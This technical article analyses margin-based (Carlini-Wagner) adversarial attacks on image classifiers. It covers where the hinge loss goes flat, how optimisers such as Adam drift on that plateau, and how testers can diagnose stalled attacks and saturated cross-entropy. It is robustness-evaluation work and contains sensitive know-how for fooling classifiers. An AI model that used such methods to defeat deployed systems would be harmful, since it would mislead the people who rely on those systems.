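# Zero-Gradient Plateaus in Margin-Based Adversarial Attacks: Causes, Diagnosis and Remedies

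## Margin-based attacks and the region where their loss is flat

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a search for a small change to an input that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Most attacks use gradient descent, which changes the input step by step to lower a loss that is high while the attack is failing. In a margin-based attack, the loss is based on the gap between the score of the class the attacker wants and the highest score among the other classes.

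Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed the best-known loss of this kind. It decreases as the target class gains on the other classes, until the target class leads by a set amount. Beyond that point is a plateau where the loss is constant and its gradient is exactly zero, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. People use these attacks to measure a model's robustness, and an attack that stalls before it succeeds makes the model look more robust than it is. Whether a plateau can cause this depends on where it begins, which published descriptions often state imprecisely.

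### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, and assigns it one of K classes. A neural network usually does this by way of scores. It computes one real number z_i for each class i, the logit of that class, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + ... + e^(z_K))

The network predicts the class with the highest probability. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so this is also the class with the highest logit, as Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues note in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018). An attacker can therefore work directly on the logits.

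*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a model err while still resembling a valid input to a human. In practice, attackers enforce the resemblance by limiting the distance between the altered input and the original. Common choices of distance are Euclidean distance (L2), the largest change to any single coordinate (L∞) and the number of changed pixels (L0). Carlini and Wagner built an attack for each but declined to say which distance is best.

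In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a class t in advance and succeeds only if the network outputs t. In an untargeted attack, any class except the true one counts as success. A "wanted class" is any class that counts as success in the given attack. In both kinds of attack, the attacker needs the network's architecture and weights to compute gradients through it.

### Two problems and a way of searching

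Attackers pose the search in two ways, and Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark for attack programs, sort gradient attacks accordingly. A fixed-budget attack looks for any success within a set distance ε of the original input. A smallest-perturbation attack looks for the nearest input to which the model gives the wanted class:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) = t

Here δ is the change to the input and C is the classifier's answer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) defines a classifier's robustness at x as the length of the smallest δ that succeeds in an untargeted attack. Fixed-budget tests usually report robust accuracy instead, which is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Only successful attacks lower this figure, so a weak attack leaves it too high.

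Gradient descent can solve neither problem as stated, because whether the classifier answers t is a yes-or-no condition. As a function of the input, this condition is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the decision boundary, the surface where the answer changes. Attackers therefore replace it with a surrogate loss, a function with usable gradients. Carlini and Wagner required only that their surrogate f satisfy f(x + δ) ≤ 0 exactly when the classifier assigns t to x + δ. They then minimised ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ), where the constant c weighs success against distance.

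For fixed-budget attacks the usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps on the input and returns to the allowed region after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write a step as

x_new = Π(x_old + α·sign(∇L))

where L is the model's own training loss, which the attack tries to raise, α is the step size, and Π is the return to the allowed region. With an attack loss that should fall, the plus becomes a minus. The return itself is cheap. Under Euclidean distance it shrinks δ to length ε whenever δ is longer than that; under L∞ it clips each coordinate of δ at ±ε. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point in the allowed region, and besides the training loss they also ran PGD on the loss of Carlini and Wagner. A loss designed for smallest-perturbation attacks thus turns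 up in fixed-budget attacks too.

### The margin and the hinge loss

The margin m is the wanted class's logit minus the highest other logit:

m(x) = z_t(x) - max{z_i(x) : i ≠ t}

In a targeted attack, the margin is negative while a class other than the target has the highest logit, zero on the decision boundary, and positive when the attack has succeeded. In an untargeted attack on an input with true class y, the margin is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the true class's logit, z_y. Everything below applies to both kinds of attack.

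The hinge loss is

L(x) = max(-m(x), -κ)

with a confidence parameter κ of at least 0. This is the formula of Carlini and Wagner, with m as shorthand for the difference of logits. The word "hinge" comes from elsewhere in machine learning; *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022), for one, uses it for this attack. Carlini and Wagner set κ = 0 by default. They offered larger values to attackers who want the model to be confidently wrong, which also helps transfer, the success of an adversarial input on a model other than the one it was made on.

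The gradient follows from asking which argument of the maximum is larger.

- **m below κ.** Here -m is larger, so L = -m and ∇L = -∇m. If j is the class with the highest other logit, this equals ∇z_j - ∇z_t. A descent step raises the wanted logit relative to its closest rival. The remaining logits play no part until one of them overtakes z_j, and then the gradient jumps to a new direction, usually without vanishing.
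- **m above κ.** Here -κ is larger, so L = -κ for every such input, and ∇L = 0. Every component is exactly zero, however steeply the margin itself is still rising.
- **m equal to κ.** The two pieces meet in a kink, and where ∇m is not zero the loss has no gradient. Along the direction of ∇m, the loss falls at the rate ‖∇m‖ just before the kink and at the rate 0 just after it.

A program must still return a gradient at the kink, and any vector -s·∇m with s between 0 and 1 is defensible. The attack code in MindSpore (2019), Huawei's machine-learning framework, takes s = 0 by setting the hinge's gradient to zero whenever the hinge's value is zero. This choice seldom matters, because a computed margin rarely equals κ to the last digit. It could matter for a run at κ = 0 that starts from the output of another attack. For example, Nicolae and colleagues observe that DeepFool, which steps towards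 the nearest decision boundary, often stops exactly on a boundary.

The plateau is the set of inputs with m ≥ κ. At κ = 0 it begins at the decision boundary and covers the whole region where the attack succeeds. When κ is above 0, the attack has already succeeded on inputs between m = 0 and m = κ, but the loss there still has its full gradient. Explanations of the attack often say that the loss goes flat once the model assigns the wanted class, which is true only at κ = 0. Xu and colleagues say this correctly, about a formula without κ. Wiyatno and colleagues correctly give the condition as a lead over the runner-up that exceeds κ, but they add that the optimisation stops there. That is true only if the hinge is the whole loss, because in a smallest-perturbation attack the distance term continues to drive the optimisation.

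How far past the decision boundary the plateau starts also depends on the model, because κ is in units of logits. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten leaves its answers unchanged but makes every margin ten times larger, so the plateau for a given κ starts closer to the boundary. The same κ may therefore correspond to quite different distances past the boundary on two models.

Why would anyone want a loss that stops rewarding further confidence? Carlini and Wagner were looking for the nearest successful input, and a loss that kept falling after success would go on competing with the distance term and could drag the result further out than necessary. With the hinge at κ = 0, as Xu and colleagues point out, only the distance is left to minimise once the wanted class has won. (The hinge came out of a comparison of seven candidate losses, two of them built on softplus, a smooth function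 whose slope is never exactly zero.)

### A linear example

A classifier with two-dimensional inputs is enough to put numbers on all this. Let the margin be

m(x) = 3·x1 + 4·x2 - 5

and let the attack start at the origin, with no limits on the two coordinates and with distance in the Euclidean sense. One model with this margin has two classes, gives the original class the logit 0 everywhere, and gives the wanted class the logit 3·x1 + 4·x2 - 5.

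At the origin m = -5, and softmax gives the wanted class a probability of about 0.7%. The gradient of m is (3, 4) at every point, and its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. A move of length d along (0.6, 0.8), the direction of the gradient, therefore raises the margin by 5d, and no other direction raises it faster. Closing a gap of 5 takes a move of length 1. The nearest successful point is (0.6, 0.8), at distance 1. DeepFool's step formula, which Nicolae and colleagues print in full, gives the same result at once:

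(|m| / ‖∇m‖²)·∇m = (5/25)·(3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8)

The two classes only tie at that point, so the attack needs a slightly larger change to succeed. DeepFool therefore multiplies its final change by a factor slightly above 1.

With κ = 0, the plateau is the half-plane where 3·x1 + 4·x2 is at least 5, and it begins at distance 1 from the origin. With κ = 5, the plateau begins where that sum reaches 10. Its nearest point is (1.2, 1.6), at distance 2, and the wanted class has a probability of 99.3% there. In general, the plateau begins at distance 1 + κ/5.

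At the point (0.9, 1.2), which is at distance 1.5, the margin is 2.5, so the attack has succeeded. The gradient of the hinge loss there is (0, 0) if κ = 0 and (-3, -4) if κ = 5. If 1.5 is also the budget of a fixed-budget attack, then 2.5 is the highest margin anywhere in the allowed region, so with κ = 5 the attack never reaches the plateau. With κ = 0, a slice of the allowed region is flat. If both logits are multiplied by ten, the plateau for κ = 5 begins at distance 1.1, which is within the budget.

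A straight-line margin is a fairly realistic simplification. Carlini and Wagner tracked the target class's logit along the line from the original image to the adversarial one, using the first 1,000 test images of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small photographs). They found that it was mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. Real networks are not exactly linear, however, and their plateaus are not half-planes.

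### The same loss in attack libraries

Many programs compute the hinge in a shifted form, max(-m + κ, 0). Nicolae and colleagues define it that way, and Perceptron's *carlini wagner* module also adds the confidence before it takes the maximum with zero. So does *l2 attack*, the reference code for the Euclidean attack. Adding a number to both arguments of a maximum adds that number to the result, so

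max(-m + κ, 0) = max(-m, -κ) + κ

The two forms differ by the constant κ, so their gradients are the same. The plateau and the kink are in the same place, and an attack takes the same steps with either form.

The two forms give different loss values for the same input. On the plateau, the shifted form is 0 and the original form is -κ. A loss of zero in the original form means that the wanted class has just drawn level, whereas in the shifted form it means that the class leads by at least κ. At the point (0.9, 1.2) with κ = 5, where the attack has succeeded, the original form gives -2.5 and the shifted form gives 2.5. Anyone who borrows a stopping rule such as "stop when the loss reaches zero" needs to know which form the code uses.

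Small departures from the formula are easy to miss. *l0 attack*, the reference code for the attack that changes as few pixels as possible, uses a fixed 0.01 in place of κ. In the linear example, the plateau would then start at distance 1.002, which is harmless.

Torchattacks, a library for the PyTorch framework, keeps the original form with κ = 0 by default, but its method of selecting logits can create a flat region unrelated to κ. To find the highest other logit, the code multiplies the wanted class's logit by zero and takes the maximum over all classes. To read the wanted logit, it multiplies all the others by zero and again takes the maximum. If the logit it is looking for is negative, the maximum returns one of the zeros instead. At the origin of the linear example, the wanted logit is -5 but the code reads it as 0, so the loss is 0 - 0 = 0 and its gradient is zero. The attack would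 stall there before succeeding. The reference code avoids this by reading the wanted logit with a sum instead of a maximum, and by subtracting 10,000 from the wanted class's entry before looking for the highest other logit.

### A different loss under the same name

Without the outer maximum, the loss is -m, the unclipped margin. It has no κ and no such plateau, so it keeps falling as long as the wanted class can extend its lead. Many papers also call this the Carlini and Wagner loss. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) prints -z_y + max{z_i : i ≠ y} under the heading "CW" and describes it as the widely used choice for untargeted attacks. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) does the same, and *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) credits the unclipped margin to the same 2016 paper. The expression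 in these papers is m, which the attack maximises. This is equivalent to minimising -m.

The unclipped margin has other names. Cinà and colleagues list a "difference of logits" among the losses that most attacks now use. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) calls its version a modified DLR, after the difference of logits ratio, a loss that divides the margin by the gap between the highest and the third-highest logit. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) explains that the modified version drops the denominator because a model that only distinguishes marked ballot bubbles from unmarked ones has no third logit. It correctly describes the result as the untargeted Carlini and Wagner loss without the outer maximum and κ. However, its formula for the clipped, targeted loss has the two logit terms in the order for an untargeted attack with t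 as the true class, so minimising it as printed would push the input away from the target class.

Some of these papers use the margin to avoid a different problem, the saturation of the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of that loss can shrink towards zero without the loss ever being exactly constant. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, 2025) traces part of this problem to rounding and underflow in floating-point arithmetic.

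A row marked "CW" in a table of results can therefore stand for several attacks. It may be the full smallest-perturbation attack with its distance term. It may be PGD on the hinge loss, as in Mądry and colleagues, who write "CW+" when κ is 50. Or it may be PGD on the unclipped margin, which has no plateau to worry about. Here is how the losses compare in the linear example, for points straight out from the origin along (0.6, 0.8):

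| Distance | Margin m | Hinge, κ = 0 | Hinge, κ = 5 | Shifted hinge, κ = 5 | Unclipped, -m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | -2.5 | 2.5 | -2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | -5 | 0 | -5 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | -5 | 0 | -10 |

Up to distance 2, the hinge with κ = 5 and the unclipped margin agree in every row, so an attack that never goes further can't be used to distinguish them. If a paper gives no formula, its code usually shows which loss it uses. A maximum, clamp or ReLU around the difference of logits means a hinge. If the code doesn't resolve the question, one can evaluate the loss at two inputs that the model assigns to the wanted class with very large and very different margins, since a hinge gives the same value for both.

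## What gradient descent does on the flat region, and when it matters

Once an attack has moved an input onto the plateau, the gradient of the hinge loss is zero, and the update rule alone determines the next step. Some rules leave the input where it is. Rules that divide by the gradient's norm without guarding against zero can fill the input with NaN values, and rules with momentum keep moving it in its previous direction for a while. How much this matters depends on how the attacker plans to use the result.

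### Update rules at a point where the gradient is zero

Plain gradient descent subtracts α·∇L from the input. If ∇L is zero, the input doesn't change, so the next gradient is also zero and the attack stays at the same point until its iterations run out. The projection in PGD doesn't help, because a point inside the allowed region projects onto itself.

A sign step also leaves the input unchanged when the gradient is zero, though it works well when the gradient is merely small. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes it as an ordinary projected gradient step whose step size depends on the current gradient. In effect, the rule divides each component of the gradient by its own absolute value, so a component of 10^-20 moves its coordinate as far as a component of 10 does. A component of exactly zero has sign 0, and its coordinate doesn't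 move. Sign steps therefore protect an attack against saturation until the gradient becomes too small for the computer to represent, but not against a plateau.

With a Euclidean budget, attackers usually divide the gradient by its length instead, so that every step has length α:

x_new = Π(x_old - α·∇L / ‖∇L‖)

On the plateau, dividing the gradient by its length means dividing zero by zero, which gives NaN ("not a number") in floating-point arithmetic. Any sum or product with NaN is also NaN, so the whole input becomes NaN and stays that way. If the program hasn't already saved a successful input, that input is lost. The Euclidean PGD in Torchattacks avoids this by adding 10^-10 to the gradient's length before dividing, so the quotient is 0 and the input stays where it is. That code uses the cross-entropy loss, so the guard matters most to people who copy the loop and replace the loss with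 a hinge. As a small side effect, a gradient of length 10^-12 produces a step of only about 1% of α.

With momentum, the update also depends on earlier gradients, so the input can keep moving after the gradient reaches zero. In the simplest version, the attack keeps a velocity v, replaces it at each step with μ·v + ∇L, and subtracts α times the result from the input. While the gradient stays at zero, each move is μ times the one before. The input therefore travels a further μ + μ² + μ³ + ... = μ/(1 - μ) times its last move before the gradient vanished, which is 9 times that move if μ = 0.9. TensorFlow's standard RMSProp optimiser also behaves this way when its momentum setting is above zero.

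The drift can be much shorter with Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that chooses its own step sizes, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Each update adds a quarter of the previous move to three quarters of the new gradient step. On a plateau the gradient step is zero, so each move is a quarter of the one before, and together they add up to a third of the move that reached the plateau. Auto-PGD also checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have improved the objective, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. No step on a plateau improves the objective, and a point replaces the best one only if it is strictly better, so with a hinge loss Auto-PGD would eventually return to the first plateau point it reached. Croce and Hein ran it on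 the unclipped margin and two other losses, so this didn't affect their results.

The method of Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, is at the other extreme. It divides each new gradient by the sum of its absolute components, adds the result to μ times an accumulated vector, and moves every coordinate by a fixed amount according to the sign of that vector. The published formula has no guard against a zero gradient. With a guard added, the accumulated vector shrinks on the plateau but keeps its signs, so the input keeps taking full steps until the last iteration. It can't leave the allowed region, because each of the T steps changes a coordinate by at most ε/T. Dong and colleagues used cross-entropy, so this too applies to people who combine their update with a hinge loss.

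Adam is the optimiser that Carlini and Wagner used almost exclusively. As Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, define it, the method keeps two running averages for each coordinate: one of the gradient, with a decay rate of 0.9, and one of the squared gradient, with a decay rate of 0.999. It moves the coordinate by α times the first average divided by the square root of the second. After a long run of steady gradients g, the averages are g and g², their ratio is 1 or -1, and each step has length α. From the first zero gradient on, both averages only decay. After k zero gradients they are 0.9^k·g and 0.999^k·g², so the k-th step on the plateau has length

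α·0.9^k / √(0.999^k) = α·r^k, where r = 0.9/√0.999 ≈ 0.9005

Adding up all these steps gives the total drift:

α·(r + r² + r³ + ...) = α·r/(1 - r) ≈ 9.05·α

The input thus drifts about nine further step sizes in each coordinate, a little more than half of it in the first seven steps.

After a shorter run the drift is slightly longer. Adam corrects its averages for having started at zero, and early in a run this correction makes the average of the squared gradients fall faster once the gradients become zero, which enlarges the steps. In the linear example, suppose Adam starts at the origin with α = 0.01 and κ = 0. Each step raises both coordinates by 0.01 and the margin by 0.07. After 72 steps the input is at (0.72, 0.72) with a margin of 0.04, and the gradient is zero. The input then drifts for about 9.6 step sizes and stops near (0.82, 0.82) with a margin of about 0.7, nearly all of which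 comes from the drift.

A program can prevent the drift by accident if it leaves the gradient as None, meaning that no gradient was computed. According to PyTorch's *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad*, the library's optimisers skip the step if the gradient is None but take it if the gradient is 0. A hinge on its plateau is still part of the computation and yields a gradient of 0, so Adam drifts.

The drift follows gradients from earlier points, so it isn't a search. On a curved network, it may carry the input across the region where the attack succeeds and out the other side. The hinge then has a gradient again, which moves the input back if iterations remain. Carlini and Wagner compared plain descent, momentum and Adam in their attack. All three found solutions of the same quality, and Adam was the fastest. This is little evidence about a bare hinge, because their loss also includes the distance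 term.

### A frozen attack with numbers

In the earlier linear example, the margin is 3·x1 + 4·x2 - 5, and the attack starts at the origin with a Euclidean budget of 1.5 and κ = 0. It takes normalised steps of length 0.3, with a guard against division by zero. One run uses the hinge and the other the unclipped margin. Both move along (0.6, 0.8), and each full step raises the margin by 1.5.

| Steps taken | Hinge: distance | Hinge: margin | Unclipped: distance | Unclipped: margin |
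|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | -5 | 0 | -5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | -0.5 | 0.9 | -0.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Both runs cross the decision boundary on the fourth step. The hinge attack then stops at (0.72, 0.96) because its gradient there is (0, 0). The unclipped attack takes one more step, to (0.9, 1.2), and stays there because the projection cancels each further step, even though its gradient is still (-3, -4).

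Suppose a random change to the input or the model now lowers the margin by 1.5, as a displacement of length 0.3 straight back towards the origin would. The hinge attack's margin falls from 1 to -0.5, so it no longer succeeds, while the unclipped attack's margin falls from 2.5 to 1 and it still does. A displacement of the same length in a random direction lowers the margin by more than 1 about 27% of the time, so the hinge attack's frozen input fails at that rate. The unclipped attack's input never fails, because no displacement of that length can lower its margin by more than 1.5.

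The frozen attack's margin of 1 depends on the step size. The attack stops at the first step that crosses the boundary, so its final margin is at most the gain from a single step, which is 5 times the step length here. With steps of 0.07, it would cross on the 15th step, at distance 1.05, and freeze with a margin of 0.25. On a hinge with κ = 0, smaller steps therefore tend to leave the result closer to failure, even though they are normally the more careful choice.

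### Inputs that start in the wanted class

An attack can also begin on the plateau. Carlini and Wagner took an all-black image and looked for the smallest change that would make their network, trained on handwritten digits, classify it as each of the ten digits. The network already classified the black image as a 1, so that target required no change. An all-white image likewise required no change to be classified as an 8.

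At κ = 0 the hinge is flat, and the squared distance to the original has zero gradient at the original itself, so gradient descent leaves the input unchanged, which is the right answer here. Momentum makes no difference because the run has no earlier gradients. Adam divides zero by zero plus a small constant, 10^-8 by default, and gets zero. Only an unguarded normalised step fails, on the first iteration.

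If κ is above the starting margin, the input isn't on the plateau and the attack moves it. Starting from (0.9, 1.2), where the margin is 2.5, a bare hinge with κ = 5 would push the input a further 0.5 to (1.2, 1.6). That extra movement is wasted unless the attacker asked for confidence.

A random start can also give a misleading perturbation size. Suppose a fixed-budget attack is run on the input (0.9, 1.2) with a budget of 0.4. Every point within that distance has a margin of at least 0.5, so the hinge with κ = 0 is flat wherever the random start lands, and the attack returns that random point. This counts as a success within the budget, but the point's distance from the input is above zero, while the smallest perturbation needed is zero. Checking the original input before starting the attack prevents this error.

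In an untargeted attack, every input that the model already misclassifies starts in a wanted class, and these inputs can distort averages. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right 80% of the time, an attack that may pick the easiest wrong class needs no change for 20% of inputs. If the other 80% need a change of average length 2, the average over all inputs is 1.6. A randomly chosen target can also be the class that the model already gives. With ten classes and a target drawn from the nine wrong ones, this happens for one in nine misclassified inputs, or about 2% of all inputs at 80% accuracy.

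Whether to count such inputs depends on the measure. Robust accuracy should include them, since the model gets them wrong. Cinà and colleagues start their robust accuracy curves at the model's ordinary accuracy, at zero budget. For their ImageNet tests (photographs in 1,000 classes), Carlini and Wagner kept only images that the model classified correctly, because including the others would have inflated the easiest-class attack's success rate.

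Studies of how an attack proceeds have a further reason to exclude misclassified inputs, which can look stable for trivial reasons. For this reason, Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used 3,000 correctly classified inputs per model to record the path of a 20-step PGD attack on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Those attacks used cross-entropy. The problem would be worse with a hinge loss, because at κ = 0 and without a random start, a misclassified input would have a constant loss and would not move. The cosine of the angle between successive gradients, one of Durgule's measures, would then be zero divided by zero.

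### Which goals the plateau helps or harms

The same frozen input can be a complete success for one attacker and close to useless for another. The table assumes κ = 0.

| What the attacker wants | Effect of the plateau | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One success within a budget | Harmless | The attack succeeds before its loss goes flat, and extra margin earns nothing. |
| The smallest perturbation | Useful | Past the boundary, only the distance term still acts, and it pulls the result back towards the original. |
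| A confident or transferable success | Harmful | The attack stops adding margin when it has barely any. |
| Success under randomness | Harmful | A small random change can push the input back over the boundary. |
| Many conditions at once | Mixed | Conditions already met leave the gradient to the unmet ones, but can easily fail again. |

The first row covers most published robustness tests. They count any success within the budget, whatever its margin, so the two runs in the linear example lower robust accuracy equally. A hinge attack that freezes at a successful point is therefore no reason to distrust the robust accuracy. The freeze only wastes iterations, since the hinge attack does nothing in the last 16 steps of a 20-step run.

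This depends on κ being at least 0. If someone enters κ = -1 by mistake, the hinge goes flat at a margin of -1, which the example reaches at distance 0.8. An attack with steps of 0.3 would then stop moving at distance 0.9, with a margin of -0.5, and report a failure even though one more step would have succeeded.

Whether this matters also depends on which point the program returns. Cinà and colleagues note that many implementations return only the last point of the run, even if an earlier one was better. Their own benchmark keeps the best point. Returning the last point is safe with plain or sign steps on a hinge, because the attack stays at the first plateau point it reaches. It is risky with momentum, because the input may have drifted out of the successful region just before the run ended.

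Even in a plain fixed-budget test, saving the attacked image may change it slightly in a way the attack didn't allow for, because stored pixels take only 256 values and each one must be rounded. Carlini and Wagner include this rounding when they report success, and where it undoes a result they repair it by changing one pixel value at a time. If the two coordinates of the linear example were pixel values between 0 and 1, rounding would move each by at most 1/510 and lower the margin by at most 7/510, or about 0.014. That is far too little to undo the attack on the frozen input, which has a margin of 1. But an image has thousands of pixels, and the effects of rounding them can add up, so an attack that ends almost on the boundary may no longer succeed once the image is saved.

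Stopping on the flat region matters to an attacker who wants confidence. In the two-class version of the example, the hinge attack stops at a margin of 1, which gives the wanted class a probability of 73%, while the unclipped attack reaches a margin of 2.5, which gives it 92%. A larger margin can also help an input transfer to another model. If a second model has the same slopes but its decision boundary lies at distance 1.3 instead of 1, the hinge attack's input, at distance 1.2, doesn't fool it, but the unclipped attack's input, at distance 1.5, does. For an attacker who only wants to know whether the first model can be fooled within the budget, the two inputs are equally good.

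## Finding out why an attack has stopped

Attacks that stop for different reasons look much the same from outside, because the input either no longer changes or changes without effect. On a hinge loss with κ of at least 0, a zero gradient means the attack has already succeeded. With cross-entropy, the gradient can vanish before the attack has made any progress, and a robustness test then counts the failed attack as robustness. A few numbers from each step are usually enough to tell these cases apart.

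### What to log

A tester should record the attack loss, the margin m and the size of the loss gradient for each input at every step. Batch averages are of little use, because one large gradient can keep the average high even when the gradients for all the other inputs are zero. The tester should compute the margin directly from the logits, whatever loss the attack uses.

The margin is needed, along with the loss and the gradient, to tell whether a stopped attack has succeeded. In two runs from the linear example, the loss and the gradient are both 0. The hinge attack with κ = 0 froze at distance 1.2 with a margin of 1, so it has succeeded. The run with the Torchattacks loss, which handles negative logits incorrectly, never left the origin, where the margin is -5.

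The gradient's size should be measured before the update rule takes signs or normalises, because both operations hide how small the gradient was. The largest absolute component is a safer measure than the Euclidean length. Computing the length involves squaring each component, and in 32-bit arithmetic the squares underflow to zero once the components are below about 10^-23. The logged length is then zero even though sign steps would still work.

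| Margin | Gradient | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| κ or more | Exactly zero | The hinge is satisfied and the attack has succeeded. |
| Between 0 and κ | Normal | The attack has succeeded, but the budget or the number of steps is too small to reach κ. |
| Below 0 | Exactly zero | The attack has failed: cross-entropy has underflowed, κ is negative, or something in the model or the code blocks the gradient. |
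| Below 0 | Tiny | Cross-entropy is saturated. Sign steps may still work, but plain steps barely move the input. |
| Below 0 and still rising | Normal | The attack needs more steps, or larger ones. |
| Below 0 and stuck | Normal | The attack follows a poor direction, jumps back and forth, or faces a model that is robust at this input. |
| Above 0 earlier, below 0 at the end | Any | The attack succeeded and then moved on to a failing point. |

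Only a stuck margin with a normal gradient counts as evidence of robustness, and it is weak evidence until the tester has ruled out the other explanations in that row.

### Where each loss runs out of gradient

With two classes, cross-entropy depends only on the margin m. An untargeted attack raises -log p_y = log(1 + e^m), where p_y is the probability of the true class. The gradient of this loss is p_t·∇m, where p_t is the probability of the wanted class. A targeted attack lowers -log p_t = log(1 + e^(-m)), which has the gradient -(1 - p_t)·∇m. The untargeted gradient is therefore close to zero while the model gives nearly all the probability to the true class, and the targeted gradient is close to zero once the model gives nearly all of it to the wanted class.

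The next table gives the length of each gradient in the linear example, at the origin (before success) and at distance 1.5 (after success). The last two columns repeat the calculation in 32-bit arithmetic after multiplying both logits by 100, which changes none of the model's answers.

| Loss | Before, m = -5 | After, m = 2.5 | Before, logits × 100 | After, logits × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, κ = 0 | 5 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
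| Hinge, κ = 5 | 5 | 5 | 500 | 0 |
| Unclipped margin | 5 | 5 | 500 | 500 |
| Cross-entropy, untargeted | 0.033 | 4.6 | 0 | 500 |
| Cross-entropy, targeted | 5.0 | 0.38 | 500 | 0 |

Untargeted cross-entropy, the usual loss for PGD, is the only one here whose gradient vanishes before the attack succeeds. The zeros in the hinge rows are exact, but those in the cross-entropy rows are underflow from positive values too small for a 32-bit number to represent.

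### Saturated cross-entropy

The gradient of -log p_y vanishes in two stages as the gap between the two highest logits, Δ, grows. One part of this gradient lowers the true class's logit, with weight 1 - p_y, and the other parts raise the other logits, each with weight p_i. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + e^(-Δ) rounds to exactly 1 once Δ passes about 17. A typical program then reports p_y = 1 and a loss of 0, and computes the weight 1 - p_y as 0. The weights p_i stay nonzero until Δ is larger still, because floating-point numbers can represent very small values near zero. In between, the attack still changes the input, but it only raises the wrong classes' logits and no longer lowers the true one.

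In the second stage, the p_i underflow too, so the whole gradient is zero. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) puts the threshold at a gap of 16.64 for 16-bit numbers, 103.28 for 32-bit and 744.44 for 64-bit.

Few ordinary models have gaps that large. Yu and Xu measured the gaps of three defended models on CIFAR-10. One, trained with TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training (training on attacked inputs), had gaps below about 10, so nothing underflowed. Another, called Neural level sets, had gaps that reached the thousands and exceeded even the 64-bit threshold for many inputs. Switching to higher precision would therefore not have fixed an attack on Neural level sets, and it made almost no difference to the measured accuracy of the TRADES model.

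Defensive distillation is the best-known defence that produced such gaps. The defender first trains a network, the teacher, with a softmax that divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature. The defender then trains a second network of the same shape on the teacher's output probabilities, again at temperature T, and uses it with T = 1. Because training divided the logits by T, the second network learns logits about T times larger than usual, and setting T = 1 at test time leaves them that large. Carlini and Wagner found that the logits' absolute values summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and to 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

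At that scale, the gradients of cross-entropy round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The designers had reported that the success rate of attacks fell from 91% at T = 1 to 0.5% at T = 100, as one would expect if the temperature was disabling the attack. Carlini and Wagner's logit-based attacks succeeded on every image, and on MNIST the average Euclidean change for a randomly chosen target rose only from 1.76 to 2.2. Carlini and Wagner also repaired an older attack by dividing the logits by T before the softmax. The same repair didn't help the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, and they could not explain why, so the vanished gradient may not have been the only obstacle.

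*Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch attack library, diagnoses a failed attack on a distilled MNIST network. The attack is PGD with cross-entropy, run for 200 steps of 0.005 with an L∞ budget of 0.3 and no random start, and it leaves the robust accuracy at 1.00. The tutorial considers whether the steps are too small or the gradient is zero. At their nominal length, 60 steps would have reached the edge of the budget, so a zero gradient is more likely, and the tutorial plots the gradient norm to check. Replacing cross-entropy with the difference of logits, with every other setting unchanged, reduces the robust accuracy to 0.00.

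The tutorial also attacks the teacher and tries the resulting images on the distilled network, which misclassifies all of them. This cross-check is useful because it doesn't need the distilled network's gradients. The demonstration uses only three images, so it illustrates the method but measures very little. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger test, with 100 images and a budget of 0.5. The original evaluation of distillation gave a robust accuracy of 95%, and the same attack on the logits gave 1%. Auto-PGD didn't help when it used cross-entropy, leaving the accuracy at 99%.

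### The same fault in ordinary models

*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) found saturation in undefended networks as well as distilled ones. Large weights are enough to widen the gap between logits, and training without a penalty on large weights does not prevent them. In one small network, many of the images on which an attack failed had a loss below 10^-8, which with two classes corresponds to a logit gap above about 18.

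Their correction keeps cross-entropy but aims it at the second most likely class, even though any wrong class counts as success. This works because targeted cross-entropy has its full gradient before the attack succeeds, as the table of gradient lengths shows. They also tried dividing the logits by a constant, and aiming at a random class or the least likely one, but aiming at the second most likely class generally worked best.

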